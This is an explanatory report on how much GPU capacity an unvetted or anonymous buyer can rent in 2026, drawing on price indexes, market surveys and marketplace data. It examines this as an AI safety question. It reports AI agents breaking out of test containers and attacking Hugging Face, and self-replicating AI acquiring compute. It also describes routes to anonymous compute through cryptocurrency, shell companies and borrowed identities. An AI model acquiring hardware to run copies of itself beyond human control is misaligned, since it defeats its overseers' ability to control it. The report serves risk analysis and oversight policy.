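# How Much GPU Capacity an Anonymous Buyer Can Rent

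## How GPU rental works and what makes a buyer anonymous

Developers train and run large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which come from the American company Nvidia. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, and many users rent instead of buying. The machines stay in the seller's data center, and the customer uses them over the internet and pays by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour. Some sellers learn a great deal about a customer during weeks of contract talks, while others learn little more than an email address.

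The amount of hardware a customer can rent without proving who they are matters to AI safety because an AI system running outside its developer's control would need computers, as would a person who wanted to misuse a model where no developer could watch. Renting is the most direct way to get them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built its RepliBench tests around four abilities an AI would need to replicate on its own: obtaining its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing itself on new computers, acquiring money or computing power for further copies, and keeping those computers without coming back under human control. The rental market bears most directly on acquiring computing power. The amount of hardware for rent limits how many copies could run on rented computers, and the time a purchase takes limits how soon they could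 start.

Defense One (2026) reported that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of their test containers and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The report drew on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to the same article, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are only a few months behind the leading companies' products. Someone who starts from an open-weight model doesn't need to steal weights and only has to find hardware.

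### One GPU, a node, a cluster

A single GPU can run a small but capable model. The 2026 paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* lists two of the smaller Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as running on one A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for $1–2 an hour. A larger Qwen model needs two of the newer H100s, which together rent for $5–8 an hour.

The biggest open models need so much memory that they run on a node, which is one server, usually with eight data-center GPUs and fast links between them. Kimi K2.6, an open model from China, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so six hold only 480. Eight hold 640, which leaves about 140 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. At the H100 prices above, a node of eight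 H100s costs $20–32 an hour.

Nvidia also sells larger units, racks in which 72 GPUs work almost as one machine. A cluster joins many nodes or racks through a fast network. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Tennessee, had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and of 200,000 five months later.

Whether a buyer needs a cluster depends on the task. Copies of a model work independently, so ten unconnected nodes will run ten copies about as well as ten connected ones. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Department of Commerce, point out that copies serving users can sit in many data centers and need fast links only within a small group of chips.

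Training a large model anonymously is much harder, because thousands of chips must continually exchange results. Heim and Egan considered a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in a 2023 US executive order. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and they assumed that a training run gets 40% of that. The run would then take about 69 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $350 million at $5 per GPU-hour. Finishing within 60 days would take 48,000 H100s in one cluster. They concluded that a provider would very likely notice such a customer, and wrote that renting even 512 chips usually meant negotiating with the provider. The 512 figure is a rough guide at best, since it dates from 2023, when chips were scarce, but 48,000 is so much larger that the conclusion holds even if the figure is far off. An anonymous renter could plausibly run existing models but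 is very unlikely to be able to train new frontier ones.

One copy of a model's weights in memory can serve many agents at once, each with its own task, and how many depends heavily on the chip. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions on a machine and adds simultaneous agents until the responses become too slow. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, Nvidia reports 1.4 agents per GPU on the H200, a close relative of the H100, and 57.5 per GPU on the GB300. Both figures are for agents that each receive about 30 tokens (word fragments) per second. That is about 11 agents on a node of eight H200s and about 4,100 on a full 72-GPU GB300 rack.

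Better tuning of the H200 may close part of that gap. Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and warned that its results might have more room for improvement. Input length also matters. In Epoch AI's theoretical model of an earlier 72-GPU rack running Kimi K2.6, total output stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users when each request has 8,000 input tokens, and at about 130 when each has 25,000.

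For these reasons, a count of GPUs alone is a poor guide to how many agents someone could run. Converting the count to H100-equivalents, the usual common unit, helps only partly. This unit expresses computing power as a number of H100s, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by an H100's. The calculation leaves out memory and the links between chips, though both matter greatly for running agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

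### Who sells, and on what terms

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. They rent out GPUs alongside storage, databases and other computing services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, mainly rent out GPUs. A marketplace lists GPUs that other people or companies own and collects the payment for them. In a peer-to-peer network, shared software lists the GPUs and handles payment, usually in cryptocurrency, and no single company owns the hardware.

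These types overlap in practice. A hyperscaler sometimes rents a neocloud's whole cluster and rents it out to an AI company, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a market report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis had also heard of customers who split up their rented clusters and sublet the parts. The owner of a chip may therefore deal only with a middleman, and the last seller in the chain has whatever information there is about the final user.

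The length of a commitment is a better guide to who the buyer is than the type of seller. SemiAnalysis, which arranges some rentals and so sees prices that aren't published online, divides the market into rentals of under three months, contracts of three months to about three years, and "offtake" deals of four to five years.

At the short end, buyers can rent on demand, by the hour or less, at a posted price and with no commitment. Spot rental is cheaper, but the provider can take the machine back at short notice, so it suits work that can stop and resume. Many providers use short-term rental to sell leftover capacity, though a few, such as Runpod and Lambda, have built a business on it. Providers leave on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, so when demand rises, the machines run out before the price changes.

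Most rental by value happens under longer, privately negotiated contracts. Ordinary companies tend to take one-year terms, as do large buyers who need a little extra. AI start-ups and smaller AI labs mostly sign for one to three years. The big AI labs sign the four- and five-year deals, reserving 50 or 100 megawatts at a time (roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300 chips), and have a say in how the cluster is built. The neocloud then borrows against the contract, and because lenders care who has promised to pay, it is hard to see how the buyer could stay anonymous. Anthropic's agreement to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor is an extreme case, costing up to $15 billion a year according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

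An unvetted buyer is therefore mostly limited to on-demand and spot rental, and perhaps a contract of a few weeks. This is the smallest part of the market and the first to sell out when hardware is short, as it did in early 2026.

### Degrees of anonymity

Banks must verify who their customers are. These checks are called know-your-customer, or KYC, and the term is now also used in the debate about cloud computing. An unvetted buyer is one whose legal identity the seller has not verified, whatever name or payment method the buyer gave.

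The most anonymous buyer gives no personal details and pays in cryptocurrency. Discussions of AI systems acting alone most often consider this kind of buyer, because creating a cryptocurrency wallet, unlike opening a bank account, doesn't require a legal person. The 2025 paper *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that an AI able to acquire it can effectively acquire resources, including computing power. The paper adds that some tests of self-replication check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. A wallet is useful to this buyer only if a seller accepts cryptocurrency and asks for no personal details.

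A far more ordinary customer signs up with an email address and a payment card. The seller knows that the card works, but the bank that issued it probably knows much more, so investigators may be able to trace the buyer afterwards. Anonymity toward the seller at the moment of sale determines whether the rental goes ahead, and it is a much weaker condition than being untraceable.

A buyer can also use a false or borrowed identity, using invented details, a stolen card, somebody else's account, or a willing person's name. Such a buyer still counts as unvetted even if they passed the seller's check, because the check did not verify the actual buyer.

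A registered company that hides who owns or controls it is an edge case. If the seller has checked the registration, the company is technically a vetted customer, but the seller may know no more about the people giving the orders than it would from an email address. The company can also sign larger contracts that are unavailable to an individual paying by card. Heim and Egan expected buyers to use shell companies, as happens in banking, and recommended that cloud providers ask for a customer's key staff and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it).

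AI agents that make purchases for their owners also make it harder to identify the buyer. The 2026 paper *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, in which a firm would establish who operates an agent, which legal person is ultimately responsible for it, what it may spend and who can revoke its authority. An AI acting on its own account would have no such legal person, so a check that reliably verified the legal person would stop it unless a human lent it their name.

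Most of the evidence about what unvetted buyers can get concerns the two middle situations, in which the buyer gives an email address and a card or uses a false or borrowed identity. Researchers can test the first by opening ordinary accounts, and the second comes to light when fraud victims complain. There is less evidence about the other two because purchases made without personal details leave few traces, and a company that successfully hides its owners looks like any other company.

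### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"Available" GPU capacity can mean the GPUs that exist, those listed for rent, those free right now, or those a given customer is allowed to rent. Confusing these meanings can cause errors of several orders of magnitude.

There are fairly good estimates of how many GPUs and other AI chips exist. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The total has grown fast since. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once.

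Very little of the world's AI computing power is open to an anonymous buyer. Meta owned roughly a tenth of it at the end of 2025 and used much of that share to choose posts and advertisements for its own users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five leading AI developers combined at that date. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 2.9 million of those, and they rent nearly everything they use. So well-known companies take up a large share of the hardware that counts as rented.

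The number of GPUs listed for rent comes from sellers' websites, and it can be lower or higher than the number actually available. It leaves out capacity rented through private negotiation. But a machine listed on several platforms may be counted more than once, and a listing may stay up while another customer is using the machine.

Free capacity is the number of machines not in use, and it can change by the hour. On-demand prices seldom change, so a price on a website is weak evidence that any machines are available.

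Cloud providers also commonly set a quota, which limits how much hardware of one type an account can use at once. A provider with thousands of idle GPUs might still allow a new customer only eight, or none. The number of GPUs a buyer can rent from one seller therefore depends on how many are free, how many the seller allows that buyer, and how many the buyer can afford.

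## What price indexes and market surveys show about free capacity

Nobody publishes a market-wide count of the GPUs that are idle and open to new customers on a given day. The public evidence is estimates of how many chips exist, indexes of what they cost to rent, and accounts by people who tried to rent them. Together, these make it possible to judge fairly well when a new customer could find GPUs to rent, but much less well how many were available.

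### The installed base and the part for rent

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and the total has probably more than doubled since. It also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so buyers received about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You found in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, 2026 sales would be about 33 million, bringing the total to a little over 50 million by the end of December. Li's figure of 2.6-fold yearly growth in computing power, from *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives nearly the same total.

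This figure is rough because most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, delivered chips take time to install, and the count does not subtract chips that owners have retired. The count also covers only dedicated AI chips from five large designers, so it leaves out the gaming cards that marketplaces rent alongside data-center hardware.

An anonymous buyer can't rent most of the 50 million. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Four of the five run large public clouds, so they rent out some of what they own. But Google, which owns about a quarter of the world total, says that only about half of its machine-learning hardware serves its cloud business, and that half includes the machines that run Google's own Gemini models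 for companies. A good part of the recent growth is also in chips other than GPUs. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom, which supplies Google's in-house TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

The most useful figure would be the share of all this hardware that customers rent for under three months. SemiAnalysis writes that most of the market runs on contracts of at least six months, but gives no percentage. In a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, each percentage point is half a million, so guesses of 1% and 3% differ by a million, and little evidence supports either guess. Subtracting the capacity that known users take up from the total also doesn't help, because the uncertainty in the total is many times larger than the remainder.

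### How the indexes work

Prices are easier to observe than quantities, and several firms now track them. SemiAnalysis bases its index of one-year H100 contracts on a monthly survey of more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers. The firm takes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of their answers and compares it with real deals, including a few that it arranged. A survey is one of the few ways to learn the prices of privately negotiated contracts.

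SemiAnalysis also runs an hourly index, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, that relies mainly on prices collected by software from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and comparison services. The index reduces each provider's prices to one figure per hour, then averages these figures, giving hyperscalers more weight. It rejects a price that jumps implausibly far in one step. If a provider's data is missing for an hour, the index uses the last accepted price for a limited time. For the H100, the firm blends in its survey results gradually so that a new survey never makes the index jump. These rules suit a reference price that people might write into a contract, but they also smooth out some of the sudden movement that a person looking for machines would most want to see.

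A third kind of index is based on completed rentals. Ornn, a company that compiles prices for computing power, uses this method, and news reports about the market often cite its figures.

Different methods of measuring rental prices give different results. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures from mid-October. An index of completed rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers was $3.53, or 29% higher. According to the article, the two shouldn't be treated as directly comparable because they cover different data and different days. The transaction index also gives more weight to high-volume rentals, and large customers usually get a discount, whereas the median of advertised rates counts a provider with a handful of GPUs as much as one with thousands.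 An unvetted buyer, who can't negotiate, should expect to pay closer to the advertised rate.

Prices per GPU-hour for the H200 in the autumn of 2026 are much further apart. Ornn's price for completed rentals was $6.53 on November 24, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報) in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*, described a company that paid $13,200 a month for four H200s, or about $4.50 per GPU-hour. The GPU cloud Massed Compute had a list price of $3.62 on October 8, according to a post on its blog, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026). The lowest rate on the comparison site GPUTable was $1.00 (*Live Cloud GPU Prices*).

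Some of this spread has ordinary causes. A customer who commits to a month usually pays less per hour than one who can leave at any time. Massed Compute's price is for the H200 NVL, a plug-in card version that lacks the full set of fast links found in an eight-GPU server. The date of a quote also matters, since Ornn's price had peaked at about $7.80 earlier in November. The $1.00 rate is the least reliable. GPUTable mixes on-demand, spot and reserved prices, and its lowest rate for one version of the H100 was under 16 cents, which would barely cover the electricity. A rate like that might be for one interruptible machine, or be a data error.

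Even the transaction prices are hard to reconcile. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80. The extra memory is valuable for running large models, but it hardly explains a price more than twice as high. The two figures are five weeks apart and probably also describe different kinds of deals. A cost estimate based on a single H200 price can be wrong by a factor of two even if all its other assumptions are correct.

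### Why on-demand prices stand still

According to SemiAnalysis, providers cut their on-demand prices when too many machines sit idle and raise them when all the machines are busy and look likely to stay busy. Between those decisions, the price stays the same while utilization, the share of machines that customers are renting, changes. Massed Compute's rate for the L40S, a smaller data-center GPU, went from $0.88 to $0.97 in a single step on September 8, 2026, according to Mills. The price posted the day before did not show whether half the machines were free or almost none were.

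SemiAnalysis's H100 prices for the winter of 2025–26, in dollars per GPU-hour, show how much a flat price can hide.

| Month | Hourly composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| November 2025 | 2.80 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–2.00 |
| December 2025 | 2.81 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–2.00 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | sold out | 1.80–2.35 |
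| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | not given | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The on-demand price range didn't change for four months, after which no capacity was left to rent. The composite index stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 throughout. Anyone following only that index would have missed the worst shortage in years, and a risk analyst might have concluded that an anonymous buyer could rent as easily in March as in October. The index probably stayed flat partly because posted prices remain on websites after the last machine is rented, and its safeguards against sudden jumps may also have contributed.

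Prices for one-year contracts did react, and they are a reasonable sign of how tight the market is. But unvetted buyers can seldom get these contracts, and SemiAnalysis collects the prices only once a month. For on-demand rental, the firm considers utilization the best fast-moving indicator of demand.

Outsiders usually have to infer utilization by asking providers or trying to rent. Because utilization is a percentage, they also need the fleet size to calculate how many GPUs are free. At 95% utilization, a provider with 100,000 GPUs has 5,000 free, while one with 1,000 has 50. A rented machine also isn't always in use. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers refused to give up on-demand machines, even after price increases, because they feared not getting them back.

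### The shortage of 2026

Few people in the industry foresaw the shortage. The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and most observers in 2025 expected their rental prices to fall as the newer Blackwell chips (the B200, B300 and GB300), which do the same work more cheaply, arrived in volume. Providers had spare machines at the time and competed on price, and one-year H100 contracts fell to $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025.

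Demand then grew faster than new chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes this growth to open-weight models, image and video generation and, above all, agents that work through long tasks and use far more computing power than chatbots. Meanwhile, higher costs held back supply. Memory chips became several times more expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators postponed data centers that no longer looked profitable. One-year contracts passed $2 in late January and reached $2.35 in March, almost 40% above the October low. By then customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

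SemiAnalysis also looked for 64 H100s or H200s (eight nodes) to rent, and half of the providers it asked had sold out completely. Most had no Hopper machines coming off existing contracts either. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single nodes. The firm compared the experience to buying drugs, and personal connections do help a buyer in such a market.

This is probably the most useful evidence on free capacity in the period, because it records an attempt to rent rather than a price. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many providers it asked or whether it eventually found the 64 GPUs. It was also looking for one block of connected machines, which is harder to find than single GPUs or nodes scattered across providers. If half of the providers had sold out completely, the other half presumably still had something. But SemiAnalysis is a well-known firm with contacts throughout the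 industry, and an anonymous buyer making the same request is unlikely to have done better.

Some capacity was still available at a high price. Amazon's customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for B200s on the spot market. At that price, a node of eight costs $112 an hour, which is expensive for a hobbyist, but a criminal group with stolen funds or an AI system that earns money from its work could easily afford it.

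The shortage lasted into the autumn. In *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a ranking of GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis published on September 23, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote that "GPU supply has gone to zero". They can't have meant this literally, since 34 providers were advertising H100s and customers were completing rentals in mid-October, and the company in Downing's article had found its four H200s. But they had reviewed 77 providers and their team had interviewed well over 200 users, so their impression carries weight for managed clusters, the part of the market they cover. They didn't set out to measure single machines rented by the hour.

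*ClusterMAX 3.0* tracks 323 GPU cloud providers, up from 209 in the previous edition, 169 in the one before that and 124 in an earlier market overview. The number of providers grew by 55% in about eight months, while the hardware they had left to sell fell to almost nothing, so counting them is a bad way to estimate how much a buyer can rent. The number matters more for oversight, because a rule on customer checks has to reach over 300 companies of very uneven quality, only 19 of which received a medal in *ClusterMAX 3.0*.

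A rental shortage also limits only those who rent. *ClusterMAX 3.0* reproduces a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that rogue agents will next try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. Full data centers would not stop such an agent, because it would use machines that somebody else is paying for.

### The easing of November

Contract prices for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November 2026, the first monthly drop on record for most contract lengths, according to SemiAnalysis data reported by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻, *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？*, 2026). Ornn's transaction prices also fell. By November 24, the H200 was about 16% below its high for the month, the B200 was about 9% below its high for the month, and the B300 was about 24% below its mid-October peak.

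Some reports described much steeper falls. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社), put the drop at 30–40% within weeks for some multi-year contracts. The same article quotes Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI and had just signed leases of three to five years for B200s and B300s at 20% below the average October price. These numbers can all be true, because the 10% is for the market, the 20% is for one buyer, and the 30–40% is for an unspecified selection of deals that probably made the news because they were extreme.

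SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was the most conspicuous seller. It has absorbed xAI and now rents out part of xAI's data centers. It cut its asking price for small Blackwell clusters from $15 to $15.50 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, about what Anthropic and Google pay to rent in bulk, according to a SemiAnalysis note to clients reported by 自由時報. Small customers had evidently been paying a premium of a quarter or more, which the cut removed. The reduced price is still well above the $3.68 that SemiAnalysis' composite index for the B200 showed in the spring, although a list price and an index average aren't directly comparable.

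The same newspaper reported that Anthropic would not renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was offering them to others from early 2027 at around $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below Ornn's price. Musk later confirmed the price cut for small clusters. At publication, neither company had confirmed the H200 story, and Anthropic's reasons were unclear.

*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, published by The Information, cites brokers who said that AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet machines they had committed to rent. SemiAnalysis had also seen subletting in the spring, when tenants did it because others would pay so much for the capacity. In November, some did it because they had rented too much. Either way, the machines return to the market through a company whose main business isn't renting out computers and which may have no routine for checking customers.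 Because these deals go through brokers, they also add supply that no website lists.

For most of 2026, according to the SemiAnalysis data in 华尔街见闻, the big labs and hyperscalers had reserved nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years. There were so few deals of under three years that their prices were not very informative. Supply then appeared suddenly because several sources of capacity arrived together. A program run by Nvidia with partner clouds is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and doesn't have tenants for all of it. A US export rule also left about 300 megawatts that had been rented to foreign customers without tenants. At SemiAnalysis' conversion rate of roughly 480 GB300s per megawatt, that would be about 144,000 GPUs if all were GB300s. Cailian Press adds that expensive credit and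 construction delays had reduced AI companies' demand, while SemiAnalysis denies that demand is weakening and says the market has started trading again.

Musk objected to reading the price drop as a general glut. He said rents were still climbing steeply for large clusters with fast networks, and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs where network speed matters little. He has an interest in saying this, since SpaceX rents out large clusters. But he also announced that SpaceX wanted to rent GB300s to run its Grok models, and only machines that were already switched on, which suggests that capacity for immediate use was still scarce in early December.

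If Musk is right, prices are falling for small clusters, which matter most here because copies of an existing model don't need the large connected clusters that are still getting more expensive. But a cluster that counts as small can still be large and expensive. One with 5,000 GPUs has 625 nodes and costs $1.2 million a day at $10 per GPU-hour.

### What a newcomer without a contract could expect

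In March 2026 a newcomer would probably have found scattered machines at best, many of them on spot terms. By early December the prospects had improved, though less than the headlines suggest. Much of the new capacity starts in 2027, and much of it is for contracts of a year or longer. Wallstreetcn gives the example of a buyer who can now reserve 20,000 GB300s from February as a sign of the market's recovery, but that doesn't help someone who wants to rent eight GPUs immediately and anonymously. That person benefits indirectly, when companies that had been making do with on-demand machines move to their own hardware and free the machines they were renting.

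The amount an anonymous buyer can rent therefore changes within months, and an estimate without a date is of little use. A shortage is also a poor safeguard, because it affects university groups as much as criminals and ends when market conditions change. It slows an operation that is trying to grow but does much less to one that already has its machines. On-demand rental has no fixed end, so a buyer who had rented 50 GPUs in October 2025 could in principle have kept them through the entire shortage by continuing to pay.

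None of the indexes can turn these impressions into a number of GPUs. A price of $3.53 applies to the next GPU-hour someone buys, and it is the same whether the provider has three machines left or three thousand. Prices also don't show how the market would respond to one large purchase. Someone who tried to rent 1,000 GPUs in an afternoon might pay the posted rate for the first hundred and find no more available. The firms that compile transaction indexes must know the rental volumes, because they weight their averages by them. Publishing those volumes would show people outside the industry how much short-term rental takes place, which they don't know now, but not how many machines were left unrented.

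## What marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks list, and what testers could rent

Some marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks publish counts of their hardware, and reviewers have tried to rent it. These platforms are a small part of the market. SemiAnalysis estimates from experience that long-term contracts make up over 90% of GPU cloud rental by volume, which leaves at most 10% for the marketplaces and every other cloud's on-demand business combined. The platforms matter here because they rent out single GPUs by the hour, often to individuals, and a customer can usually complete the purchase on a website.

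### How a listing becomes a rental

On Vast.ai, a company-run marketplace, hosts own the machines. They range from people with a gaming PC to certified data centers. A host installs Vast.ai's software and creates an offer that sets a price per GPU-hour, the smallest number of GPUs a customer can rent, and an end date. When a customer accepts, these terms become a contract that the host can't change. If a host with four A100s rents out two at $2.00 and then raises the price to $2.50, the first customer keeps paying $2.00 until the contract ends. Vast.ai collects the customer's money and pays the host.

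The customer can leave at any time. The host has agreed to keep the machine running until the end date but is physically able to switch it off sooner. A host who does so gets a lower reliability score, which later customers can see.

Vast.ai runs spot rental as an auction. Several customers can bid for the same GPU, and the highest bidder's program runs while the others pause. Anyone who pays the full on-demand price displaces them all. A paused customer's data stays on the machine, but the customer can't run anything there until their bid wins again.

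Runpod posts hourly prices for two tiers, "secure" and "community", and the community tier draws on outside hosts. In September 2026, the plug-in card version (PCIe) of an H100 cost about $1.99 an hour in the community tier and $2.89 in the secure tier, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026). Customers choose a tier and a region but don't learn whose machine they will get. *Runpod*, a SemiAnalysis review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reports that several customers started and stopped machines repeatedly until they got a good one. Some hardware owners rent out their machines only through Runpod. The same reviewers could test one small provider's hardware only by renting it there, according to *FarmGPU* (Nanos, Nishball and Patel).

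Akash, a peer-to-peer network, uses a reverse auction, in which sellers bid and the buyer chooses. Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* describes the steps. A customer picks a type of GPU and submits a container, which is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. Providers then bid for the job. The customer sees each bid's price and the provider's region and uptime record, then accepts a bid. The customer pays the price in that bid until they close the job. If no provider bids, the customer can't rent a GPU, regardless of the average price shown on the website.

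Payment on Akash is more roundabout. The quarterly report *Akash Network* (Javed, 2026) describes the system that took effect on March 23, 2026. The customer's payment automatically buys AKT, the network's cryptocurrency, on the open market. The network destroys those coins and issues ACT, a token with a stable dollar value that its holders can't trade. The provider receives the ACT and can convert it into AKT at the market price. Both sides therefore deal in dollar prices, and every rental creates demand for AKT.

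Akash guarantees a level of uptime only for clusters reserved for a fixed term under a separate quote. On-demand customers must judge a provider's reliability by its record. A March 2026 upgrade lets the network publicly record why a rental ended when the customer did not choose to end it, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*.

io.net is a network on the Solana blockchain, where software matches jobs to machines and handles payments and disputes. Machine owners earn the network's tokens as well as rental income. The tokens may give them a reason to connect hardware that few customers want, which matters when interpreting the network's size.

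### How many GPUs the platforms count

The largest totals are the least detailed, and none of those below separates data-center chips from gaming cards, or free GPUs from rented ones. io.net claimed over 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026, but it is unclear how many had paying customers. The marketplace GPU.net advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers on its homepage, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *GPU.net*. Runpod manages over 20,000, according to the SemiAnalysis reviewers. Vast.ai has more than 17,000 GPUs from over 1,400 providers, or about 12 each, according to an article that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC republished. The source is weak, but the size is plausible for a marketplace of small hosts.

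Vast.ai also mentions more than 10,000 listings, but the same GPU can appear in several of them, because a host who lets customers rent part of a machine creates overlapping offers. A machine with two GPUs appears as two offers of one GPU and one offer of two. If the same pattern holds for a machine with eight, it produces eight offers of one GPU, four of two, two of four and one of all eight. Adding up the GPUs in those 15 offers would give 32, four times the real number.

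Akash is much better documented. Its public interface divides each provider's GPUs into active, pending and available, and the sample provider in Akash Network's documentation has a single gaming card. Three readings show how the network has changed. The oldest is from a dashboard that Akash Network published in November 2024. The second comes from TokenPost, which gives averages for the first quarter of 2026 from a report by the crypto research firm Messari. The newest is from *Akash Network AKT* (2026), a blog post about Akash as an investment. In the table, the free GPUs for 2026 are the total minus those in use.

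| Date | Providers | Total GPUs | In use | Free | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 73 | 645 | 427 | 218 | Akash Network |
| January–March 2026 (average) | 58 | 334 | 84 | 250 | TokenPost |
| June 23, 2026 | 61 | 249 | 119 | 130 | *Akash Network AKT* |

All three readings ultimately come from Akash's own data and include gaming cards. People often mention Akash as a source of anonymous computing power, but in June it had fewer GPUs than 32 ordinary eight-GPU servers. AMBCrypto (2026) reported 217 "available" GPUs on Akash in about May, which could mean the total or only the free ones.

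Akash Network's summary of 2025 claimed more than 1,000 GPUs and an average utilization of 60%. Messari's utilization figure for early 2026 was 33.7%, and even that looks high, since 84 is only 25% of 334. Averaging daily percentages while the network was shrinking might explain the difference between 33.7% and 25%. TokenPost reported that capacity had fallen by 57.5% in one quarter, which implies a previous average of about 790 GPUs.

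Subsidies probably explain much of the drop. In *Prop 315*, a funding request from early 2026, Akash's developer, Overclock Labs, reported that its programs had brought in over 1,100 high-end GPUs since they began. Several of the contracts were about to expire. The company asked for about $790,000 from the network's common fund to keep 24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 A100s for another year. It had dropped a plan for 32 of the newer B200s because they were scarce and expensive.

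The request is also the best available guide to what kinds of chips Akash has. Besides those 120 data-center GPUs, it lists 24 workstation cards and eight gaming cards under an earlier program. If all 152 GPUs stayed, they made up about 60% of the network in June. So Akash has its more powerful hardware largely because a fund paid for it, and the supply depends on the next funding decision as well as on how many owners have idle machines.

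*NVIDIA A100 GPU Guide 2026*, from Akash's blog, reports that seven providers were listing 222 A100s on August 16, 2026 (Narahari, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the total two months earlier, when the whole network had 249 GPUs of all types. A large provider may have joined over the summer, or the listing may include GPUs that a provider could supply but had not connected. A buyer who wants hardware immediately can rent only connected machines.

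Akash's revenue gives a rough check on how many GPUs customers were renting. TokenPost puts its rental revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $253,250, or about $117 an hour. If all of that came from H100s at $2.73 per GPU-hour, Akash's average H100 price in November, it would pay for 43 of them running around the clock. The H100 price was probably lower in the winter, but even at the $1.50 that Overclock Labs budgeted for, the revenue would cover only 78. Customers were therefore not renting hundreds of H100s, whatever the listings showed. The number of rentals rose by 27% that quarter while revenue fell by 45%, so many of the new rentals were probably small.

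### What happened when testers tried to rent

SemiAnalysis tested the platforms for ClusterMAX 2.0, an earlier edition of its ranking of GPU clouds. That edition covered 84 providers and appeared in November 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*. The wider market still had spare on-demand machines then, so the shortage of 2026 can't explain the failures.

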